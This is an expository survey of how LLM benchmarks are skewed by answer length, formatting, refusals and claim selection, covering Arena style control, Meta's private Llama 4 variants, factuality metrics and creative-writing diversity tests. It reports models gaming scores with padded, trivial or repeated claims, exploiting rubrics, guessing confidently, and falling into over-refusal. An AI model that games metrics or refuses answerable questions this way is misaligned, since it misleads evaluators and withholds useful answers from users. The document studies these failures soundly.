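| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small versions of larger models, dropped the most after the correction for length and formatting. Both had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The leader stayed the same, so long answers do not explain the whole ranking. Controlling for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini only from 6th to 8th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 11th. A feature with a small coefficient can still greatly affect the rank of a model that uses it heavily.

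Showdown's results a year later were similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth when Scale AI controlled for length, and OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting. Showdown also corrects for loading time, because its users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suspects that users took a longer wait as a sign of more thought, but says there may be another explanation.

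In April 2025 Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, extended the correction to emojis and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to classify the tone of each conversation's answers on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But in the full regression, the coefficient was 0.03 for a very positive tone, close to zero for emojis, and 0.24 for length. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more restrained tone, rose.

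The site, now called Arena, has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the web search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there and Arena wanted to study this first. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and added terms to correct for two further biases in those votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account. These corrections cover only what the organisers thought to measure, so other biases may still affect the ranking.

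### Llama 4 and private variants

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it entered an experimental version of Maverick on LMArena that differed from the one people could download. This was a larger problem than the model's tone. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

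A company that chose Maverick for its rank would have received a model that answered differently from the one voters liked. Style control can reduce the effect of some of those differences on the score, but the adjusted score would still apply only to the model that voters saw.

Developers could also gain from choosing among several models before release. Meta's 27 private variants gave it 27 chances at a high score, and Singh and colleagues show why this inflates the result even if no variant is better than the rest. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is on average too high. Their simulation figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In a clearer experiment on the live site, they entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four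 other models scoring in between.

Each of those scores had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so the difference is unsurprising. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ, which adds to the gain from choosing the best one. Two candidate versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them.

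Developers who test more variants also collect more of the site's prompts, and training on such data improves scores on similar prompts. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

Arena still lets developers test several variants in private. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants a score listed before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. These votes should remove most of the luck from a best-of-27 score, but they won't remove the advantage of having picked the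 variant whose style voters like best.

### When length carries substance

The main objection to style control is that good answers are often long because they contain more useful information. In the example above, P may have padded 800 answers, or those 800 questions may have needed several steps, which P explained and Q skipped, while the other 200 had short answers that Q more often got right. In the second case, P deserved its wins on the long answers, and style control removed credit for real ability from its score. As with the optional essays, the records fit both cases equally well.

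Statisticians call length a post-treatment variable here, because it depends partly on which model wrote the answer. Adjusting for length therefore also removes any real advantage a model gains through it. LMSYS acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The style coefficient measures the effect of length itself only if length is uncorrelated with unmeasured quality once the regression has accounted for the models and the other features. The correction also works only if length helps every model about equally, on every kind of prompt. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies style control to a French chat arena, warns that the adjusted strength "should not be read as pure skill".

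There is evidence that longer answers can score higher because they contain more substance. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges graded answers against lists of criteria. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a typical correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. Yet one family of answer sheets averaged about 520 characters per answer and another about 230, and their mean scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. The longer answers to a question usually met more of the criteria, and the judges were evidently rewarding that rather than length itself. A correction based on the correlation alone would have penalised those answers for meeting more criteria.

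Votes without such a list look less reassuring. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the losing ones, even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. Voters may be unable to check either answer and so favor the longer one, since length is easy to see.

Defenders of style control can reply that leaving length out of the regression is also an assumption, because it credits a model with every vote it won through length, including votes for padding. If length's effect is partly padding and partly substance, the fair comparison lies somewhere between the plain ranking and the controlled one. A model that leads both rankings then has a good claim to its place, while P and Q, which change places, need a closer look. Developers who know that long answers win also have an incentive to train models to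 write them.

Assigning answer length would give firmer evidence than either ranking. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) did something close to this after rejecting a statistical adjustment for length as excessive. Training for style had shortened the model's answers about tenfold and changed how often an automatic detector found disclosures in them. The researchers then asked versions of the model for answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared them by requested rather than actual length. Varying the requested length reproduced most of the change. This shows that length was enough to cause a difference of that size, but not that it caused the change in the original training.

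Style control also doesn't measure how well P would answer at an assigned length, which matters to many buyers. It estimates how voters would judge P's answers without the average bonus for length, but P still chose how long to make those answers. If a company told P to use half as many words, P might cut the padding, or it might cut the steps that made its answers correct. Finding out would require a test with an assigned length.

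### Length in rubric-based scoring

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, gives long answers another advantage. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers about health, awards points for each criterion an answer meets, so an answer that mentions more things has more chances to score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured a related effect in medical answers graded by models. Among answers to the same question graded by the same judge, doubling the length was associated with an improvement of 1.3 places in rank on one set of questions and 3 places in simulated six-turn conversations, after accounting for which model wrote each answer.

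OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) therefore reports HealthBench scores with an adjustment for length. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how much the score rose with each additional character. The adjusted score is

adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000)

with length in characters. The penalty c differs between versions of the test. Every 500 characters above 2,000 cost 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench, 3.92 on its harder subset and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions. Shorter answers gain at the same rate.

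For OpenAI's models, the length adjustment is small but can change their order. GPT-5.2 Instant had a higher raw score than GPT-5.5 Instant, 51.5 to 50.9, but its answers were about 220 characters longer, and after adjustment it trailed 50.6 to 51.4. The adjustment is much larger for a model that writes longer answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose answers on the hard subset averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After adjustment, KMed-31B trailed 25 to 41. Working back from the answer lengths gives raw scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so KMed-31B led before the adjustment.

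An adjustment of 16 points needs a well-measured slope. OpenAI estimated its slopes on its own models, and it is uncertain how well they fit a model from another developer at twice the reference length. The choice of slope can decide the conclusion, as *MeditronFO* (2026) shows. It trained existing models further on medical material, and one of them, Apertus-70B, gained 10.0 points on HealthBench while its average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. *MeditronFO* subtracted 1.47 points per 500 characters, OpenAI's slope for HealthBench Professional, which left a gain of 4.6. With OpenAI's slope for HealthBench itself, 2.99, the adjustment would be 10.8 points and the gain would disappear. *MeditronFO* also used a different model as grader, so that slope may not be right either. The training may have improved the model's medical answers by several points or only made them longer.

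Measuring the slope by changing the instructions is better than estimating it from answers whose length the models chose, because the same model answers the same questions at each setting. But it does not isolate length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, and used the resulting slope to adjust the scores of ten models. It describes the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis, partly because eight of the ten models were not used to estimate the slope. It also points out that the instruction changes an answer's content as well as its length. A model told to give more detail about a drug may add its side effects, which gives the grader more facts to check.

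## The choice of what to say

Longer answers tend to win more votes and meet more of a rubric's criteria. A score based on the share of an answer's statements that are true can instead favor shorter answers. A chatbot asked about the life of a minor footballer can give his nationality and position but leave out the transfer dates it would have got wrong. It can also pad the answer with safe remarks, keep to vague statements or say that it doesn't know. Which of these choices raises the score depends on the scoring rule.

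### Scoring a text claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so marking the whole answer right or wrong loses most of the information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead splits the text into short claims with one piece of information each, checks each one against a chosen source, and reports the share that the source supports. For example, "She was a Danish chemist born in 1901" contains three claims. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 67%.

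Min and colleagues asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check the claims against Wikipedia. They did not score requests that a system declined. The last row below shows what the scores would have been if each refusal had counted as zero.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
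| Score over answered requests | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score with refusals as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT fell from 16 points to 8 when refusals were counted. Its score was 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure, so declining to answer about obscure people would raise its average. Ending answers early would also raise it, because claims near the end of an answer were less accurate in all three systems.

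The measure has these weaknesses because it covers only precision, the share of an answer's claims that are right, and ignores recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. As Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model can produce one correct fact far more easily than fifty, yet both answers would have perfect precision. When they trained a small Llama model on its own highest-precision answers, its precision rose by 11 points, but it stated about a quarter fewer correct facts.

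*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It retrained one model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. The version trained with one method, FAITH, made an average of 0.6 claims per biography, down from 27.6, and had the highest precision of all. On a second set of prompts, it often made no checkable claims. Its precision there was 10% if those answers counted as zero and 78% if they were excluded.

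### Adding recall

Recall is hard to measure because nobody can list every fact that a good long answer might contain. Wei and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by choosing a number, K, of supported facts that would be enough. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes K as the point up to which a user cares about recall. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) adopted the resulting measure, F1@K, in *VERISCORE*. For an answer with T claims, of which S are supported:

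precision P = S/T

recall R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. Compare a system that makes 10 claims, all of them right, with one that makes 60 claims and gets 48 right:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10/10 = 1.00 | 48/60 = 0.80 |
| Recall at K = 64 | 10/64 = 0.16 | 48/64 = 0.75 |
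| F1@64 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| F1@10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

At K = 64 the long answer, despite its 12 errors, scores much higher than the short one. At K = 10 the short answer scores higher, and the order changes between K = 12 and K = 13. How much a system gains by saying more therefore depends on the choice of K.

F1@K can even reward guessing. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half of the current F1@K. For the short answer at K = 64, this threshold is 14%, so the system can raise its expected score by adding claims that are probably false. Once an answer has K supported facts, another claim helps only if it is more likely to be right than the answer's average claim.

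Real rankings show the same conflict. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. But its F1@64 was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4 at K = 178.

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so adding a wordy model can lower the other models' scores. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Chen and colleagues consider K too arbitrary and instead report the number of supported claims alongside precision.

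### Trivial, repeated and irrelevant claims

Counting supported claims works only if the claims are worth making. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *CORE* that a biography that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would have perfect precision. They trained Mistral-7B to write biographies full of trivial or repeated facts, and scored them with FActScore before and after applying a filter.

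| Biographies by Mistral-7B | FActScore | FActScore with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model, also reached 82% after training on trivial facts, and fell below 1% with the filter.

The filter starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". Each claim gets a weight of −log(p), where p is its estimated probability given those statements. A certain claim has a weight of zero, and one with a probability of 1 in 8 has a weight of about 2.1. The filter then selects the set of claims that has the greatest total weight without any claim implying another, so ten paraphrases of a fact count once.

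Sometimes the scoring software creates the repetition. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, the tool Wei and colleagues used, turned one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Song and colleagues' method extracts only claims that a search could verify and ignores opinions and advice. Human raters preferred its lists of claims 93% of the time. But a system can still keep its precision high by giving opinions, which don't count, instead of facts it might get wrong.

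A claim can also be true, new and informative but irrelevant to the question. Chen and colleagues asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers then compared several training rewards by having a model judge how often the trained model's answers were better than the original's.

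| What the training rewarded | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the highest precision gave the least preferred answers, even though it stated many more correct facts than the original model. F1@K would not have detected the problem, because it combines precision with the number of correct facts.

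When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims before scoring, the precision of methods that produced long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general prompts. These drops are probably too large, because the filter also removed many relevant claims. Two people checked a sample of its decisions and found that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results had a larger effect, lowering precision by about 20 points and changing the ranking of the methods.

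### Listing the facts in advance

A tester can decide beforehand what an answer should contain. *VeriFact* (2025) does this for 1,096 prompts, each with a set of reference facts. The content is then part of the assigned format for scoring, although the system doesn't see the reference facts.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) also weight the facts by importance in *Beyond Precision*. Their software retrieves documents on the question and extracts facts from them, and a model rates each fact for relevance and how central it is to the topic. Recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts. If three facts have weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, an answer with only the most important one has a recall of 50%, compared with 33% if the facts were weighted equally.

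They tested six small or older models and concluded that models do better on precision than on recall. That was true of all six on biographies, but on LongFact three had higher recall than precision. One of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made about eight claims for every reference fact. It had the highest recall of the six, 44%, and the lowest precision, 29%.

An answer about a patient's medical record can contain no false statements and still leave out an allergy the doctor needs to know about. A check of accuracy alone would miss that omission. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) asked models questions about patients' charts. In a sample of answers, 99.2% of the statements were faithful to the chart, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, included only 78% of the facts in the reference answers, and the weakest result was 28%.

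Recall alone has the reverse problem, because a model can raise it by including everything. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found that models trained to satisfy lists of criteria exploited the lists this way. Adding a reward for answers containing only necessary, correct parts reduced the problem.

### Declining to answer

On short factual questions, the main choice is whether to answer. Amatya and colleagues measured accuracy with and without refusals on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. FLAME, another of the five training methods, raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the model also refused more questions, 85% instead of 81%, and its accuracy on all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

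One common remedy is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. *Thomson* (2026) uses it for a cleaned version of SimpleQA and explains that it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal". With n questions, m attempts and c correct answers, the score is 2c/(n + m). The formula has the same form as F1@K, so here too another attempt raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. The untrained model in Amatya and colleagues' test scored 5.7%, so it would have gained from any guess with a 3% chance of being right.

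Scoring by plain accuracy over all questions encourages guessing even more. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe that when a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical one that says when it is unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. Their point about expected scores is certain, but it does not show how much of the problem these benchmarks cause.

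They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A system whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and at t = 0.9 it costs nine. The tester, rather than the system, now decides how sure is sure enough. By repeating the test with different thresholds, the tester can also see whether the system adjusts.

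Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use a penalty of one point in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 difficult questions. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect)/(all questions)

A model that declined every question would have scored zero, which at the time would have placed it fourth out of 36. This is no longer a good strategy, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an updated version from October 2026, with a score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly. It therefore still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

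The same test reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. A model that knows very little can do well on this measure by declining to answer. A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, 4%, but the tiny LFM3-1.7B is close behind at 8%. Before the update, a model with about a billion parameters led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* on this measure with 1%.

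Declining to answer can be valuable. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but Llama gave false answers to 30% and Gemma to 59%. Almost all of the difference came from Llama's refusals. Someone who can look up the missing answers would be better off with Llama. But in the same test, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which could make them much less useful.

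Training can make a model refuse too often. One method that Amatya and colleagues examined, KnowRL, gives two points for a correct answer, one for declining and minus one for a mistake. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. In several of their runs, the model ended up refusing nearly everything. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and describes a run in which the model soon declined every question.

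### Vague and hedged answers

A system can also answer less precisely than the question requires. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "Sometime in autumn" in place of "September 30". In AA-Omniscience, if the correct value is 24.8, the answer "25" counts as partially correct, which earns no points but avoids the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that is unsure of the last digit therefore scores no worse by rounding than by declining to answer.

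Hedging is a weaker signal of doubt than readers might expect. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40%. The study also included questions that left out something essential, such as which person or place they were about. Models attempted 471 of these and got 52% wrong. They stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information in only 27 cases. In the rest, the model chose which question to answer without telling the user.

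### Asking a model about its own output

If a system has written only what it can write well, a tester can follow up with questions the system did not choose. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using two designs.

The first compared writing an answer with picking the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing but worse at picking, and on 7 of them, both models did. On a summarization task, GPT-4 chose the correct summary every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. People's accuracy was high in both cases.

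In the other design, models answered multiple-choice questions about texts they had just written. For example, a model wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick out that summary from several others. The researchers used only texts that people had judged correct, and the models still made frequent mistakes. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

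These results fit the idea of a choice gap, because a writer can choose among many acceptable summaries, while a person or model picking from a list must deal with whatever errors the tester put there. But the comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the researchers assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. In the image experiments, one program drew the pictures and different programs answered the questions, so the errors do not show that any system misunderstood its own work.

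Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Exams for people rely on "keystone questions", which a person can normally answer only by understanding the concept. For instance, a student who can explain the rules of a limerick can usually tell whether a poem follows them, so a teacher doesn't need to test both. Mancoridis and colleagues report that language models often answer keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept, and argue that this undermines benchmarks built on such questions. A model that explains a rule but misapplies it may understand the rule in part, but its explanation would still be a poor guide to how well it could use the rule.

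It is uncertain whether current models still have these gaps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the 19% on subtly wrong summaries is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do. Even if a newer model answered more questions about its writing correctly, the gap could remain, because its writing may have improved too.

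## Creative writing

Fiction doesn't have to be factually accurate, and it leaves a system even more to choose. A model told only to "write a story" picks the characters, the setting, the plot and usually the length. Readers then judge the kind of story it produces most often. Even if that story is excellent, it may be weak evidence of how well the model would write the detective story or wedding poem that a user wants.

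### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four recent models for a story 20,000 times in total, using five simple prompts such as "Tell me a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias", appeared in 88%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

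This repetition becomes visible only when someone reads several stories from the same model. A single story about a lighthouse may seem fresh, but further samples show that the model's stories vary little unless someone asks for something different. About half the stories in this collection feature a lighthouse.

The favourite does not simply reflect the models' training data. The developers of OLMo, one of the four models, publish its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search the 78,958 stories from the later stages of its training. Fewer than 4% contained any of the 11 words, and many of the others involved copyrighted characters or adult content. They speculate that training steers models away from such material and towards the safest stories, which would be a form of avoidance, but they did not test this. They also did not grade the models' stories, so it is unknown whether the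 models write better about lighthouses than about other subjects.

Removing repeated words from models' stories may not make the plots more varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a procedure for rejecting overused names as they are proposed, which removed up to 95% of the excess name repetition in stories from 20 models. But *StoryScope* (2026), which compared five models with human authors on 10,272 prompts, found that the models' narrative choices still set their stories apart after editing had changed the style.

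### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured this narrowness by asking 20 models each of 1,100 questions ten times. Each question, such as a request for a riddle or a name for a grey filly, allows many good answers. Two answers count as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. A trained classifier made these decisions and agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

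The benchmark also combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer, a user asks for another with probability p = 0.8. If uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, the score is

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹uᵢ

where the sum includes only answers that differ from all earlier ones. Suppose that one model gives the same perfect answer ten times, while another gives ten different answers of quality 5. On a single sample, the first model wins by 10 to 5. Over ten samples, it scores only 2.2, because nine of its answers add nothing, and the second model still scores 5.

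| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The tiny Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers, but many were poor, so its utility was low. Larger models in the same family often gave less varied answers than smaller ones. These models are now old, but *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) also found that neither larger nor newer models reliably produced more varied ideas.

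Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the questions themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Zhang and colleagues then showed three models their own earlier answers and asked for a different one each time. This raised the models' variety to roughly that of the eight people, whereas a general instruction to be original had helped only slightly. The models could therefore produce other answers but seldom did so by default. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since one person asked to recommend a car eight times would probably repeat some answers too.

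### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching between models would give users little extra variety, because different models give similar answers. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

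A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret because two answers to the same request share a topic and often a length and tone, however different their ideas. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original experiments. The original answers are therefore still repetitive when measured against these pairs, but less so than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

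Both groups of researchers asked for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of the answers from 15 newer models. That share is high, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

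*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by ten models with a human baseline of short stories posted on a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. All the stories respond to the same 44 prompts from the forum. The test is to decide which of two stories has a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, it was usually the closer match, in 80% to 90% of cases for most of the larger models. When the reference and one of the two were both by people, the human story was the closer match only 31% of the time.

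Software made most of these judgements, but it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. Some difference from the baseline is expected, because the baseline compares stories by different people, while each model's figure compares stories by that one model. This cannot explain the similarity between different models, however. When human annotators were given a reference story by one model, they judged a second model's story closer to it than a person's story 91% of the time.

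Showing the models earlier stories and asking for a story as different as possible helped little here, although a similar method had worked in NoveltyBench. This may be because many NoveltyBench answers are a single name or fact, which is easier to replace than a plot.

### Pron vs Prompt

These studies measure range, but they don't show whether a model's own choice is the one it writes best. *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, exchange titles with Patricio Pron, an award-winning novelist who writes in Spanish. Each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60. GPT-4 wrote one set in Spanish and another in English. Six critics and literary scholars rated the synopses from 0 to 3 without knowing who had written them. Three compared Pron's texts with GPT-4's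 Spanish ones, and the other three compared them with the English ones.

Marco and colleagues report that Pron easily beat GPT-4. He averaged 1.94 for creativity, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4 in Spanish and 0.76 in English. For originality of style, he averaged 1.70, compared with GPT-4's 0.36 in Spanish and 0.63 in English.

GPT-4's ratings were higher when it used Pron's titles instead of its own, by 57% for originality of style, 45% for suitability for an anthology, and 30% each for attractiveness of style and for having a voice of its own. Pron's ratings were also higher when he used GPT-4's titles, by 10% for originality of theme, 9% for creativity and 6% for originality of style. He told the researchers that he had disliked GPT-4's titles, "so I tried to take them in completely different directions".

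A system's own choice can therefore lower its score, as it did for students who chose the wrong essay topic. GPT-4's rating for originality of style was 36% lower with its own titles than with Pron's, so its choice gap was negative if the target use is writing to titles from someone like him. A contest in which each writer used only their own titles would have hidden this difference and understated how well GPT-4 wrote with a good title.

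The experts could see the titles, but good titles probably did not make the texts below them seem better, because Pron's texts scored no better under his own titles than under GPT-4's. The experts also rated Pron's titles above GPT-4's, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 improved because it was assigned titles or because those titles were better. Dull titles from a third person might not have helped it at all. The evidence for the improvement is moderate. Of six qualities tested, four had p-values between 0.01 and 0.04, and the p-value for creativity was 0.15. A strict correction for six tests would require a value below about 0.008. The contest involved only one novelist and one model, which is several generations old.

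A newer experiment with Korean poetry had a similar result. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers studying Korean literature ranked sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set contained a human poem and two by GPT-5.2, one in its default form and one written with guidance on form. First place earned two points and second place one. On average, each judge gave 26 points to the default poems, 45 to the guided ones and 49 to the human ones. GPT-5.2 could therefore write much more natural poems than it did by default. This doesn't show that the guided poems were better, because the judges ranked only naturalness.

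### Adding constraints step by step

A tester can also make the request gradually more specific and see how quickly the quality of the writing falls. Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) did this in *CS4*. They reasoned that a model asked for a story about a dragon can reproduce a good one from its training data, but will find fewer stories to copy as the tester adds requirements.

Their test works as follows:

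1. GPT-4 writes 39 constraints for each of 100 story ideas. For half of the ideas, it derives them from an existing human story, which ensures that a story can satisfy them all.
2. GPT-4 writes a base story for each idea without seeing the constraints.
3. The model under test revises the base story to satisfy the first 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints, in about 500 words.
4. Another model judges how coherent the new story is and which constraints it satisfies.

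A story's quality score is its coherence, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the share of constraints it satisfies. A story with a coherence of 0.9 that satisfies half of its constraints scores 0.45. Atmakuru and colleagues treat a small fall in this score as the number of constraints rises from 7 to 39 as a sign of creativity.

In early trials, ChatGPT tended to avoid the difficulty of the constraints by writing fantasy stories, in which almost anything can happen and nearly any list of constraints can be satisfied. Atmakuru and colleagues therefore limited half of the ideas to realistic fiction. The shared base story also makes the results easier to compare, because a logical flaw that ruins a detective story may not matter in an adventure. But it means that the test measures revision more than invention.

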